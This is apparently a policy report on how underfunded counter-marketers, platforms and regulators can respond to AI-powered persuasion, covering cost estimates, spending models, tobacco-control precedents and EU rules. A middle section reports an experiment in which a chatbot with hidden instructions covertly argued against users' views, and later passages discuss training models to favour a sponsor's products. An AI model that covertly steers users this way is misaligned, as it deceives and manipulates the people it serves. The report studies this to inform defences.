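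In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people saw it, and hearing the other side changed an argument's influence without removing it. These results are encouraging for a counter-marketer with a good case and a small budget. But the experiments repeated arguments far less than months of paid promotion would, and an AI can produce a good argument each time.

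None of these experiments had people talk with a persuasive chatbot and later with an honest one without being told that the first had lied. None varied how many conversations each side had, so they cannot show how many honest replies it takes to offset ten misleading ones. The correction experiments measured belief immediately afterwards, and the vaccine trials included no rival chatbot arguing against the vaccine. Government leaflets did as well as a chatbot among parents who had heard only from the health side that day. It is not known whether they would do as well an hour after a fluent AI had argued the opposite.

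## What a spending gap does to the outcome

A counter-marketer can send more honest replies when each one costs less. AI has made replies cheaper to write but not to deliver, and the richer side can pay for more delivery. How much that helps the richer side depends on the price of delivery and on how much influence each extra dollar buys.

### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of winning one voter's support for a policy with an advertisement or a chatbot. They began with two experiments on more than 10,000 people. In one, some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher who wanted students without legal immigration status to pay the same college fees as other state residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points of the gain remained five weeks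 later. In the other experiment, which covered three policies, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

Participants had to watch the advertisements, but viewers at home do not. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of the effect would remain if the advertisement ran before a YouTube video. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, the most cautious answer. One per cent of the lasting 5-point effect is 0.05 points, or one voter for every 2,000 views. Campaign professionals put the price of 1,000 views in the 2024 election at about $50, so persuading one voter would cost about $100.

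The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk with the chatbot. Fifty-five people typed at least one message, so each conversation cost $3.63 to obtain. Running it cost about 5 cents more. If one conversation in twenty changed a person's view, each persuaded voter cost about $74 (20 × $3.68).

The AI's writing made up only 1.4% of the $74 cost of persuading one voter. If the AI were free, that cost would fall to $73. If the advertisements cost half as much, it would fall to $37.

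When the advertisement offered people $1 to talk, the cost fell to $53 per voter, though only 73 of the 102 people who started a conversation wrote a second message. Recruiting from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, lowered the cost to $48. But Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

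Invitations on Meta could reach far more people, but few accepted. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, fewer than 1% wrote the chatbot two messages. If one in twenty of those changed their mind, the campaign would win about one voter for every 2,300 people who saw the invitation. That is close to the one in 2,000 assumed for the YouTube advertisement, even though the chatbot was far more persuasive among people who talked to it.

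The comparison between $100 and $74 depends heavily on the adjustment for real-life conditions. Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of its size in the survey but did not reduce the chatbot's effect. Other adjustments give very different prices.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
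| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's price from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom. Treating them differently is reasonable because a person who types replies is paying attention. But people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid survey-takers did, so some reduction in the chatbot's effect seems fair. Advertisements are cheaper than the $74 conversation if they keep more than about 1.4% of their survey effect, even when the chatbot keeps all of its own.

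Chatbots have become more persuasive since Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 and 2025. In an experiment that Velez and colleagues finished in October 2026, one open conversation moved support for a policy by 21 points. If that gain faded at the same rate, about 8 points would last and a persuaded voter would cost about $46. This updated estimate is rough because the policies and participants differed.

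Delivery costs also vary widely. The Instagram video on fearmongering cost $8.25 per thousand showings, while *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports about $34 per thousand for advertisements that asked social media users to follow reliable health sources. Those advertisements cost $978 in total and won about six followers, at $164 each. A persuasive version of the advertisement for the CDC's account cost less per click than a neutral one ($2.17 compared with $3.74), but persuasive wording did not help the other health source.

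### When the persuader owns the chatbot

The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for conversations, because users start them. Velez and colleagues tested how much influence such an owner could secretly gain. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups, then paid them to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks.

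One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these two also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

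Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share, but 40% of the group still never came across the subject.

The hidden arguments also had little effect when they appeared. Velez and colleagues estimated that the arguments moved the people who received them by about 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, while the chatbot in the open conversation wrote about 212.

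The owner also risks losing customers. People in the hidden-persuasion group used the chatbot as much as the others during the experiment, but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

A small effect can still be valuable to an owner with many users. If the 1-point shift is real, it would add 100,000 supporters among 10 million users. A campaign paying $74 each would spend $7.4 million to win that many. The true shift could be zero or nearly 4 points, and it might fade. A comparison of advertising budgets would miss any such influence, because the owner spends nothing on delivery.

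A counter-marketer could try to undo the shift with open conversations. These have about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion, so one conversation for every ten users would roughly cancel it on average. But it would be hard to find enough willing people. If users accepted invitations as rarely as they did on Meta, inviting all of them would undo less than a tenth of the shift. Exposing the hidden instructions would probably work better, since the chatbot's influence depends partly on users not noticing them.

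### What campaigns spend on AI

Nobody publishes total spending on political chatbots, but researchers do track political advertisements made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 of them in the US midterm campaign by early September, up from 33 advertisements and about $20 million in May. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the project's count had reached 220 by mid-October. Final spending was $187 million, which Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the advertisements.

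These sums cover the cost of showing the advertisements, not of making them. They are also too low, because no federal rule makes advertisers disclose their use of AI, as the Wesleyan Media Project points out, and more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

Advertising made with AI is still a small part of the total. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put all advertising for the midterms at more than $7 billion by late October, so the $187 million would be under 3%. The party with more AI advertisements doesn't necessarily have more money behind it. In Georgia's Senate race, 93% of the advertising money in the second half of October favoured the Democrat, a ratio of about 13 to 1 against the party that used AI more.

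AI may appeal most to candidates with less money. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran AI detectors on the websites, emails and X posts of candidates in 12,977 US campaigns between 2023 and 2025. They found more AI content over time, and more from challengers than from incumbents. Challengers usually have smaller budgets, but they may also differ from incumbents in other ways. The detectors also make mistakes.

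The AI industry's own political spending is a separate matter. WYSU (2026), a radio station, reports that political groups focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July. That money supports candidates who might regulate AI or leave it alone, and it can pay for ordinary advertisements.

### A model of the gap

A simple model can illustrate how a gap in money might turn into a gap in influence. It is not an estimate of any real campaign. Suppose that each side's effect grows with the square root of what it spends on delivery:

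effect = strength of the message × √(delivery spending)

On this assumption, a campaign needs four times the money to double its effect. Early spending reaches new people, while later spending mostly reaches the same people again. Suppose also that the two sides' messages are equally strong and that one side's effect simply subtracts from the other's. The share of the persuader's effect that the counter-marketer cancels, or the offset, is then:

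offset = √(counter-marketer's delivery spending ÷ persuader's delivery spending)

If the persuader spends $10 million and the counter-marketer $1 million, the counter-marketing offsets √(1/10), or 32%, of the persuader's effect. At one reply for every three commercials, the usual ratio on American television from 1967 to 1970, it offsets 58%. At Georgia's ratio of 13 to 1, it offsets 27%.

Production costs hurt the poorer side more. If a persuader with $10 million and a counter-marketer with $1 million must each spend $0.5 million on writers, actors and filming, they have $9.5 million and $0.5 million left for delivery. The ratio becomes 19 to 1 and the offset falls to 23%. If AI removes the production cost for both, the ratio returns to 10 to 1 and the offset to 32%.

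Free production shrinks the persuader's lead by about 9%, but cheaper delivery widens it. If the price of showing a message halves, both sides can show twice as many. Both effects then grow by 41%, and so does the difference between them. If one unit is the effect that $1 million buys at the old price, the persuader's lead grows from 2.2 to 3.1. The counter-marketer would still cancel 32% of the persuader's effect, but public opinion would move further towards the persuader.

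Platforms that sell cheaper access to users would therefore tend to help the richer side, while cheaper tools for making messages would help the poorer one. So far, AI has mostly cut the cost of making messages, which in this model helps counter-marketers. But a counter-marketer that already gets its advertisements free from an agency or a charity has little left to save on production.

A stronger message can also make up for a smaller budget. In the model, a counter-marketer outspent 10 to 1 would match the persuader's effect if its message were about 3.2 times as strong. By an estimate the National Cancer Institute cites, the anti-smoking messages of 1967–70 were, in the model's terms, almost ten times as strong as the cigarette commercials. But few messages countering an AI persuader will be as new to their audience as those were.

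### If returns do not diminish this way

The square root is a convenient assumption, and the size of the offset depends a good deal on it. If effect instead grows in proportion to spending, the second million buys as much as the first, and a side that spends a tenth as much as its opponent offsets only a tenth of the opponent's effect.

| Situation | Ratio of delivery spending | Offset with the square root | Offset if effect is proportional to spending |
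|---|---|---|---|
| One reply for every three commercials | 3:1 | 58% | 33% |
| $10 million against $1 million, all spent on delivery | 10:1 | 32% | 10% |
| The same budgets, with $0.5 million of production costs each | 19:1 | 23% | 5% |

Making production free would then double the offset from 5% to 10% without changing the size of the persuader's lead. Halving the price of delivery would double that lead.

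There may also be a minimum effective dose, below which people see a campaign too rarely to notice or remember it. Suppose that this minimum costs $0.75 million at current prices. A counter-marketer that spends $1 million on delivery clears it and cancels 32%, but one that must first spend $0.5 million of that on production falls short and cancels nothing. By cutting the production cost, AI would take the second campaign from having no effect to having a moderate one. Halving the price of delivery would also help, because the remaining $0.5 million would then buy enough showings to clear the minimum.

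The shape of the curve also affects where a counter-marketer should spend. If a persuader spends $1 million in each of a country's ten equal regions, a counter-marketer with $1 million in total could spend $100,000 in each region or all of it in one.

- With square-root returns, spreading the money cancels 32% of the persuader's total effect, and concentrating it cancels 10%.
- With proportional returns, both plans cancel 10%.
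- If a region needs at least $200,000 before a campaign there has any effect, spreading the money cancels nothing. Spending $200,000 in each of five regions cancels 22% with square-root returns above that minimum.

The evidence for diminishing returns is suggestive. Chen and colleagues' cheapest conversations came from a small pool of people, so a campaign that wanted more conversations would have to pay more to reach people outside it. They also note that advertising costs more as an election approaches and campaigns compete for the same slots. The anti-smoking messages of 1967–70 appear to have had their largest effect on teenagers in the first year.

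Velez and colleagues looked at dose more directly by estimating, from people's earlier conversations, how often the chatbot would find an opening to raise basic income. The third of users with the most expected openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the hidden persuasion had no larger effect on them. This fits diminishing returns, but the evidence is weak because all the doses were small and the margin of error was wide enough to hide a real difference.

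Other findings favor heavier advertising. The drink-driving campaigns with the best results bought plenty of airtime, which would make sense if ads need a minimum amount of exposure to work. Psychologists have also found that people tend to believe a claim more as they see it more often, so repetition still has some value. A counter-marketer that can afford to should run different amounts of advertising in similar towns and compare the results before committing its budget.

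### Making the persuader pay for reminders

A counter-marketer can also try to get more out of each showing of its advertisement. *Poison Parasite Counter*, by Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, tested a method in which the counter-marketer copies the look of the rival's advertisement and puts a strong rebuttal into it. When people next see the original, its familiar look reminds them of the rebuttal. The rebuttal is a "parasite" because the rival's spending on the original also pays for these reminders.

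One of the psychologists' seven experiments imitated a large spending gap. People saw an advertisement for an invented politician, Walter McKinley, nine times over 16 days. On the third day, some saw a reply that copied the advertisement's design, some saw a reply with the same counterclaims in a different design, and the rest saw no reply. Immediately afterwards, the reply that copied the design lowered people's willingness to vote for McKinley by 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 for the reply in a different design. By the last day, the reply in a different design no longer had a detectable effect. People who had seen the copied design were still 0.74 standard deviations less willing to vote for McKinley than those who had seen the different design.

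The psychologists tested whether the copied design was simply a better advertisement. They asked some people for their opinion of McKinley right after they saw a reply, and the two replies worked equally well. The copied design worked better only among people who saw the original again before they answered, as the memory explanation predicts.

The method also affected real donations. Before Michigan's 2018 primary election for governor, the psychologists showed 299 people in other states a genuine advertisement for Gretchen Whitmer, the leading Democrat. Some then saw an opponent's genuine reply, and others saw one of two versions of it that reused Whitmer's design. Each person chose which of the two candidates would receive a 10-cent donation. Whitmer got it from 90% of those who saw no reply, 75% of those who saw the ordinary reply, and about 60% of those who saw either redesigned version.

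The psychologists also report success with video. Before the 2020 Super Bowl, they took a commercial for TurboTax, a tax-filing program, and overlaid a message saying that its maker had spent $10 million lobbying against free automatic filing. People who watched the game then saw the original commercial, which the company had paid to air.

The experiments do not show how much of an advertisement's effect the method cancels, because everyone saw the original. The conditions also favored the method more than ordinary life would, since people had to stay on each page for a set time and gave their opinions right after seeing the original again. A counter-marketer would still have to pay to show the reply once to everyone it wanted to reach. In the 16-day test, 227 of the 557 participants dropped out, though at similar rates in each group.

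The method suits a campaign that shows the same AI-made video many times. It would be much less useful against a persuader who uses AI to make a new video every day, because viewers wouldn't see any one design often enough for it to remind them of the reply. A chatbot has no fixed advertisement to copy, so the reply might instead imitate whatever stays the same, such as the chatbot's name, its logo or the label on its sponsored suggestions. Nobody in these experiments talked with a chatbot, so this is only a reasonable guess.

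### When to spend

A small budget may achieve more at some times than at others. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, explored this in a simulation with 30 AI agents, each with an invented age, job and home. The agents repeatedly read each other's opinions on whether economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, then rewrote their own. One AI campaigner argued that it can, and another, the challenger, argued that it cannot. Each could send 250 messages and sent them early, late or evenly over 25 rounds.

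The campaigner for the claim did best when the two sides spent at different times. It gained 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 when it spent early and the challenger spent late, but only 0.06 when both spent early and 0.03 when both spent late. The challenger therefore did best against an early or late campaign by matching its timing. But whenever the timing matched, the campaigner would have gained by changing when it spent, so no pair of schedules was the best choice for both sides at once. Spreading spending evenly over time was never the best choice for either side.

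This would suggest that a counter-marketer should hold back its money until the persuader starts to spend. The suggestion is tentative because the listeners were AI agents, and groups of AI agents tend to agree more than groups of people do. The differences were also small, and the margin of error for the average advantage of avoiding the other side just reached zero, although the same pattern appeared with a claim about vaccines and in a divided population. When Nasim and Fay replaced the AI agents with a numerical formula, both sides did best by spending late. The two campaigns always had equal budgets, so the simulation did not test the effect of a spending gap.

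When Nasim and Fay told the AI to argue that the measles vaccine causes autism, 97% of its messages argued the opposite. A campaigner who used that model without checking its messages would have paid for messages that supported the other side.

Nasim and Fay also describe an earlier simulation by Qasmi and colleagues, in which a debunker spent heavily at the start, gained ground quickly and then had too little left to keep it. That simulation also represented listeners as numbers that changed according to a formula.

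Evidence from people favours spending late when there is a fixed date, such as an election. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a message moved support by 13 points, but only 5 points of that shift remained five weeks later. At that rate, a message shown the day before the vote would be worth about 2.6 times as much as the same message shown five weeks earlier. If the price of delivery rises by more than that factor as the election approaches, the earlier message is better value. Chen and colleagues' figures are consistent with such a rise, since Google's published prices for YouTube advertisements ran from $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, while campaign professionals reported $50 for the 2024 election.

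Unlike voters, who decide by polling day, customers of a company that sells through a chatbot can buy at any time. A counter-marketer that spent its whole budget in one month would leave customers with only the company's version for the rest of the year. Steady reminders make more sense here, as they did for anti-smoking campaigns, whose benefits lasted a few years at most after the funding stopped.

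## What follows for platforms and policy

A counter-marketer with a tenth of the persuader's money can lose even if it times its messages well. Governments and platforms can improve its chances in four ways, each with a precedent in health policy: giving it free space, protecting its budget, restricting the persuader, or placing duties on the companies that make chatbots.

### A guaranteed reply

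In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine, the rule behind the free anti-smoking messages, in a case about a writer who wanted airtime to answer an attack on him. The Court reasoned that because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government could make licence holders share theirs.

The right to answer commercials did not last long. Environmental campaigners asked for airtime to answer commercials for leaded petrol and cars with large engines, and in 1971 the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had no good reason to treat cigarette commercials differently from these. The FCC then faced the prospect of replies to a large share of all advertising, and in 1974 it announced that ordinary product commercials would no longer trigger the fairness doctrine.

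The FCC dropped the rest of the fairness doctrine in 1987. The case began when a peace group in Syracuse, New York, asked a television station for time to answer advertisements promoting a nuclear power plant. The FCC decided that the doctrine discouraged debate, because a station could escape demands for free airtime by avoiding controversial subjects. Congress had voted earlier that year to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. The D.C. Circuit let the FCC's decision stand in 1989.

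The rule would be hard to revive for the internet, which has no shortage of frequencies. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. In a 2024 case about state social media laws, a majority of the justices reasoned that a platform exercises its own free speech rights when it selects and arranges the posts in a feed. A law that made Instagram carry anti-vaping messages would have to overcome both precedents.

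The legal position of chatbots is less clear. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other judges disagree, American law gives the government more freedom to require advertisers to state plain facts than to require them to make an argument. A short required health warning under a paid recommendation for nicotine pouches would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than a required rebuttal of what the chatbot told the customer.

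A health agency cannot see private chatbot conversations, so the chatbot's operator would have to deliver its reply. For example, whenever the chatbot recommended a nicotine product that someone had paid to promote, it could show a message from the agency underneath. The agency could write one message for each type of product without reading anyone's conversation.

This would reach everyone who received the promotion, which a separate campaign could not do. But the reply would be general and would not answer the particular arguments that had persuaded the customer. The operator would also control how prominent it was. After 1970, stations put anti-smoking messages where few people would see them, and a chatbot company could do the same with the reply, for example by putting it behind a link. An operator that hid its sponsorship would never show the reply.

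Governments can avoid the free speech problem by paying for space, as Congress did when it bought anti-drug advertising and asked media companies to match it. Platforms can also donate space, though they can stop at any time. Google, for instance, gives eligible charities up to $10,000 a month in search advertising. In the square-root model, a counter-marketer that is outspent 10 to 1 cancels 32% of the persuader's effect. Enough free space to double its delivery would raise that to 45%.

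### Money that survives a change of government

In 1998 the large cigarette companies settled with 52 states and territories. As the Colorado General Assembly's *2026 tobacco master settlement agreement forecast* explains, the governments gave up their health-related claims in return for yearly payments that never end. The settlement did not require them to spend the money on reducing smoking. Kentucky divides its latest payment of $94.4 million equally between funds for early childhood and health care and earmarks none of it for tobacco prevention, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

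In fiscal year 2026 the states will collect about $7 billion from the tobacco settlement and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. They will spend 3.4% of this on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. The CDC recommends that they spend $3.3 billion in total, or about 15% of the revenue, and only Maine spends as much as the CDC recommends for it.

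State spending on tobacco prevention has also been unsteady. It fell from $749.7 million in 2002 to $456.7 million in 2012, rose to $764.8 million in 2025, and was cut again in 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

Later settlements have had similar trouble. The e-cigarette company Juul agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion, yet *States Shortchange Tobacco Prevention* (Tobacco Reporter, 2024) describes continued underfunding. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) reports that the much larger opioid settlements came with loose suggestions about spending and few strict requirements. Washington, D.C., has debated whether to use its share for services that taxpayers already fund, according to *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026).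 *Dubious buys raise alarm over local control of opioid cash* (CBS News, 2026) found that much of the questionable spending in 2025 came from counties and cities whose officials often knew little about addiction.

Tips From Former Smokers had even less protection, because it depended on the federal government's yearly budget and on the staff who ran it. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced the closure of the CDC's smoking office. CBS News' *The quit‑smoking ads that helped millions are ending* reported at the time that the advertising contract was due to expire that autumn. The commercials went off the air around September.

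Congress restored the office's funding late that summer, but that did not revive the campaign. The staff were still on paid leave in mid-2026 while courts considered the layoffs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump*. The CDC eventually offered states $40 million to air old Tips commercials, down from the usual $65 million, and it was unclear whether anyone would make new ones.

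Calls to stop-smoking lines then fell. Quit for Life, which runs lines in 19 states, received 25% fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Calls fell by about 45% in Texas, but by 25% in California and 18% in New York, states that kept some anti-smoking advertisements on the air. The loss of advertising could explain this pattern, but some lines had also cut their services, which may have discouraged callers. Nobody compiled national figures, because the federal employee responsible had lost their job.

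Tobacco companies gave millions of dollars to political organisations linked to President Trump in the year the Tips campaign ended. The Philadelphia Inquirer found no definitive evidence that the donations caused the cancellation. Adult smoking fell to 9% in 2025 (Stobbe, 2026, *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*), but the campaign was on the air for most of that year.

Three other sources of money have lasted better. One is the fee that tobacco companies pay for the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products. The centre also lost staff in April 2025, but by March 2026 the government had reversed most of its 229 layoff notices, according to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*. The CDC's office remained closed. Cutting the centre saves taxpayers nothing, which may have helped protect it. Tobacco companies also need the centre to authorise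 their new products, so they had their own reasons to want it working.

The fees did not protect the centre's policies. In 2026 the FDA adopted guidance favourable to flavoured e-cigarettes over the objections of its commissioner, Marty Makary, who cited the guidance when he resigned.

The second is Florida's constitutional amendment, which came after the legislature had nearly ended the state's youth campaign. In fiscal year 2025 Florida spent $87.4 million on prevention. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that tobacco companies outspent the state by 6.7 to 1, compared with 104 to 1 in Alabama and 235 to 1 in West Virginia.

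The foundation behind the "truth" campaign is the third case. The 1998 settlement gave it money directly, so no legislature could divert the payments. But the largest payments depended on the companies keeping more than 99% of the cigarette market, and their share soon fell below that. The settlement also barred the foundation from vilifying the companies. The cigarette maker Lorillard accused it of breaking this clause, and the dispute lasted until the Delaware Supreme Court sided with the foundation in 2006. The foundation survived because it had saved and invested some of the early money.

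A government could charge a levy on what sponsors pay for chatbot promotion and give the money to an independent foundation for counter-marketing. With a 10% levy, sponsors would outspend the foundation 10 to 1, however much they spent. A levy of about a third would bring the ratio to 3 to 1, as it was in the Fairness Doctrine years. A company that used its own chatbot to promote its interests would pay nothing, because it buys no advertising.

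A foundation protected from politicians is also protected from voters. People may accept that in a permanent anti-smoking foundation, but a publicly funded body that argued about politics would be much harder to defend. If its money came from the AI industry, it might also become reluctant to see the industry shrink.

### Limits on the persuader

Many countries have gone well beyond the American ban on broadcast cigarette commercials. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty commits more than 180 members to a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, as far as their constitutions allow. An AI equivalent might forbid paid recommendations of nicotine or gambling in chatbots, or cap what a campaign spends on persuasive conversations. Such limits would protect people whom counter-messages don't reach, and they wouldn't depend on how well anyone argues back.

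In the United States, even tobacco advertising has some constitutional protection. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules that kept tobacco advertisements away from schools, partly because they restricted more speech than was needed to protect children.

Political speech has much stronger protection. In 1976 the Court struck down limits on what candidates and their supporters could spend. It held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively louder voice, which is what a counter-marketer wants a spending limit to do. In 2010 the Court also protected independent political spending by companies and unions.

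Legal tradition is one reason for the difference. Another is that voters use political advertising to choose the government that would enforce the limits, so a party in office could use those limits to protect itself. Challengers may need advertising more than incumbents do because voters know them less well.

Other democracies accept more restriction. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, gives the larger parties free broadcasts and limits campaign spending. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The ban does not cover the internet, but *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) notes that the Electoral Commission applies the spending rules to the cost of placing and targeting online advertisements. A campaign that paid for a chatbot to text voters would presumably have to count that cost too.

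### How platforms responded to the EU's rules

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 leaves the content of political advertisements alone and sets no limit on spending. It regulates what sponsors must reveal and how they may target people. It covers messages by or for parties and candidates, and other messages that someone has designed to influence a vote or a law. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor. A longer notice must give:

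- the person or organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor
- the amount spent on the advertisement and on the whole campaign
- the source of the money, including whether it came from outside the EU
- figures on how many people the advertisement reached and how they responded.

Publishers must keep the notices for seven years. In the month before a vote, larger publishers must deal with complaints about related advertisements within 48 hours. According to the law firm Freshfields, sponsors may use personal data to target advertisements only under strict conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before an election.

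Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the rules fully applied. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company complained of complexity and legal uncertainty, and argued that the targeting rules would leave people with less relevant advertisements. Google also withdrew. Twitter and Google had likewise stopped running political or issue advertisements in France in 2019, after the country introduced new rules.

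The companies gave up little money. Parties and other political advertisers in Germany spent around €14 million in the three months before the 2025 federal election, while Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 was more than $160 billion. A rule that makes a small line of business expensive may lead companies to drop it.

Critics disagree about who is to blame. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) accuses Meta and Google of a calculated refusal to follow the rules. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, thinks the EU overreached by adding limits on targeting to a transparency law.

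Both think the result helped the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). According to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation*, the AfD accounted for only 2.75% of German political advertising on the major platforms before the 2025 election. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the two largest centre parties about five times as much each. The AfD lost little when paid advertising ended, and its posts could still spread widely. This argument is plausible, but the spending shares do not measure how many votes the advertisements had been winning.

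Political advertising continued on Meta's platforms after the company banned it. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* describes a count by the Hungarian research organisation Political Capital, which found that 14 candidates from Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026. Meta identified and removed 19. The others avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events or government projects. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' advertisements still running in Ireland too, although Meta rejects those that break its rules once it learns of them.

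A political advertisement that goes undetected carries no political label, so voters see less information about its sponsor than they did before the regulation. Meanwhile, Meta at first rejected every advertisement from Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking organisation. Faktograf was later able to advertise articles on domestic and European politics, but Meta still rejected those about President Trump's threats towards Greenland.

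When cigarette commercials went off the air in 1971, anti-smoking messages lost most of their airtime too. A limit on all paid messages also limits counter-marketers, who may have no other way to reach people. A law could avoid this by exempting public health bodies and fact-checkers, but then someone would have to decide who qualifies.

The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting on 4 November to review early experience and make compliance easier. Who Targets Me points out that easier compliance might not bring the platforms back.

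### Duties on AI companies

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Like the first warnings on American cigarette packs, this rule is cheap, mild and easy to check. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label identifying a chatbot as AI did not reduce its influence, while disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its influence.

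They suggest Regulation 2024/900 as a better template because it requires sponsors to identify themselves and, where they target people, to explain how they chose the audience. They state that the regulation does not govern chatbots. However, its definition of political advertising covers messages sent "by any means", so a court might apply it to a party's own chatbot. It would be much harder to apply to a company that covertly built its opinions into a general assistant.

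An intent disclosure based on this template would name the sponsor, the aim and the relevant instructions. A company could get around it by training a model to favour its products or politics, which would leave no instruction to disclose. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a review of 24 randomised trials in which the effects of labels on AI content varied widely with their design, timing and source, so a regulator would have to test its notice before requiring it.

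Article 5 of the AI Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A chatbot that made a calm, one-sided case from true facts would probably fall outside the ban. How the Act will be enforced is still being worked out. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* that under draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

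A law could go further and require chatbots to be accurate when they promote something. Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims weakened its case for conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. Governments already forbid false claims in ordinary advertising, so they could extend that ban to sponsored product recommendations. Chatbots could still mislead by omission, for example by praising a nicotine pouch for producing no smoke without mentioning the risk of addiction. In politics, the rule would also require a regulator to judge disputed claims.

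Auditors could check what a chatbot does in practice by asking it the same questions every week, comparing its answers with those of its rivals, and looking for sudden changes. They would not need access to users' conversations. These audits would catch a bias that the company had trained into the model, but could not show whether anyone had intended it. For that, auditors would need internal instructions and training records, which companies regard as trade secrets.

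Cigarette companies were similarly secretive until lawsuits and settlements forced them to open millions of pages of internal documents. Historians learned from these what the companies had known and planned, but only decades after the advertising. Auditors of chatbots would need regular access while the promotion was still running.

An archive lets outsiders do some of this work without special access. The Federal Trade Commission has published the cigarette companies' promotional spending since the 1960s, and outsiders rely on its figures to know that most of the money pays for discounts. Meta's Ad Library provides similar records of individual advertisements. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used it to analyse more than 110,000 advertisements by 968 candidates and 453 parties across 25 countries in the 2024 European elections.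 Since October 2025, researchers have had no such record of new political advertising on Meta in the EU.

An ad archive's usefulness depends on how accurately its ads are classified. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, explains that Meta identified political and social issue ads through advertisers' own declarations, automated checks and human review. Sponsors who did not declare themselves could escape notice, as the Fidesz candidates later did.

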